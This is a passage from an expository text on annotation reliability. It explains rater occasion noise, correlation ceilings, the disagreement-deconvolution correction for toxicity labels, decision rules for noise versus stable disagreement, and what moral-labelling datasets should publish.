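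If the target is an average label, the highest correlation we can expect from a model is the square root of that average's reliability. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, collected 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street scenes felt, about seven per image. The averages had a reliability of 0.525, so the ceiling was about 0.72, slightly below the 0.737 they report. They estimated that the ceiling would be about 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.87 with twenty. Their model's correlation with the averages was 0.262, and twenty ratings per image would raise that to only about 0.31, so most of the shortfall came from the model rather than the labels.

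### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, made an early attempt to allow for occasion noise when scoring models. They wanted to know how many people would agree with a classifier's decision, not how often it matched the majority label. They defined a rater's *primary label* as the one she would give most often if she labelled an item repeatedly and attentively, with no memory of her earlier answers. For two-option labels, the method works as follows:

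1. Group items by how divided their labels are, and find the flip rate r in each group from retests.
2. Calculate how often a label departs from the rater's primary label: q = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
3. Correct each item's split of labels: (observed share − q) / (1 − 2q).
4. Draw new test labels from the corrected split and score the classifier against each of them.

Their main example was a set of 1.8 million online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, which included 100,696 retests. For comments where 55% to 60% of the labels were "toxic", raters changed 29.1% of their labels on retest, so q was about 0.18. With that q, a comment with six "toxic" labels out of ten has a corrected split of about 65 to 35.

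Gordon and colleagues measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The correction lowered the score of a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority label from a perfect 1 to 0.73, and the score of a real classifier from 0.97 to 0.73. When the task was choosing the intended meaning of a word, which produces little disagreement, the hypothetical classifier still had an accuracy of 99.7% after the correction.

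They describe the imaginary classifier's results as the best that any classifier could achieve. That is true of accuracy but not of AUC, which depends on ranking. A classifier would have a higher AUC if it ranked a comment that 90% of people call toxic above one that 60% call toxic than if it treated the two alike.

The correction is rough. In 2,662 rater-comment pairs, the rater had labelled the comment at least three times, so her most frequent label was known. On these pairs, the correction closed 27% of the gap between accuracy measured with single labels and accuracy measured with the most frequent labels. For AUC, it closed 36% of the gap.

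For datasets without retests, Gordon and colleagues predict each rater's labels from those of similar raters and treat the prediction errors as noise. This method therefore counts a rater's stable view as noise if nobody else shares it. On web pages rated for adult content, it gave an average q of 0.23, while actual retests gave 0.05. A project that relied on it would have dismissed much settled opinion as noise.

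Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, used a similar correction to estimate how much of a classifier's error no model could avoid. About three raters labeled the emotions in each short text. Estimates of the unavoidable share ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the method, and only a lower bound of about 33% held in all his checks. These estimates apply to a model that ignores who is answering. A model that knew the rater might avoid some of this error, but the analysis used no retests that could show how much.

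Users also seem to mind some errors more than others. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences about laptops and jackets. Three of the classifiers had the same accuracy, 73%, but people judged a classifier less accurate when its mistakes were on easy sentences. This supports giving more weight to errors on cases where nearly everyone agrees. It doesn't show that people would forgive errors on contested moral cases, which may not be ambiguous in the way the study's difficult sentences were.

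### From result to action

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turned the distinction between noise and lasting disagreement into a decision rule. They proved in general that single labels can't show how much disagreement persists but repeated labels from the same rater can, as datasets A and B illustrate. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. If many abstain, the rule is to ask for more information. Otherwise, it is to adapt to individuals if the disagreement persists and average it away if it doesn't. They tested the rule only on simulated data, and they acknowledge that lasting disagreement may come from different readings of the task rather than different values.

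Their rule doesn't separate level differences from stable patterns, which call for different remedies in moral labelling.

| Main source of variance within cases | To learn the population's view | To learn each person's view |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise | Add raters; a majority vote is reasonable; check whether the question is vague | Repeat cases in separate sittings; offer "either is acceptable" |
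| Level differences | Give reference points; adjust levels to rank cases, but keep the original labels | Estimate each rater's level from cases that everyone labels |
| Stable patterns | Recruit raters who represent the population; report the split, not only the majority | Check for misreadings, then model individuals or groups |
| A mixture | Add raters; report the split after allowing for noise | Average each rater's repeats before comparing raters |

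Adjusting levels can remove much of the disagreement, as Lin found with language models that rated interviews for depression. Two of the better configurations, picked at random, disagreed on 40% of participants about whether the person needed follow-up. Resetting each configuration's cut-off using 40 labelled participants halved the disagreement to 20% and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. The remaining disagreement arose because the configurations ranked participants differently.

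In the invented wrongness ratings, occasion noise makes up 48% of the variance within a case, stable patterns 39% and level differences 13%. A project that surveys opinion should keep the stable patterns in its data. A company with a single content policy should first check what the raters disagree about, then treat the stable patterns as a reason to clarify its rules.

### What a dataset should publish

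Other researchers can repeat these calculations only if the dataset includes the necessary records. Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit rater identifiers. Inoshita couldn't apply his noise correction to one of his datasets for that reason. A moral dataset should include:

- **Raw labels.** Every label as the rater gave it, before any averaging or filtering, with a random code for the rater, a code for the sitting, the date and the position of the case in the sitting.
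- **Variance components.** An estimate and a 95% interval for each component, with the model and the scale it uses.
- **The retest design.** Which cases the raters judged again, how the project chose and disguised them, how long it waited, how many raters dropped out and whom it excluded.
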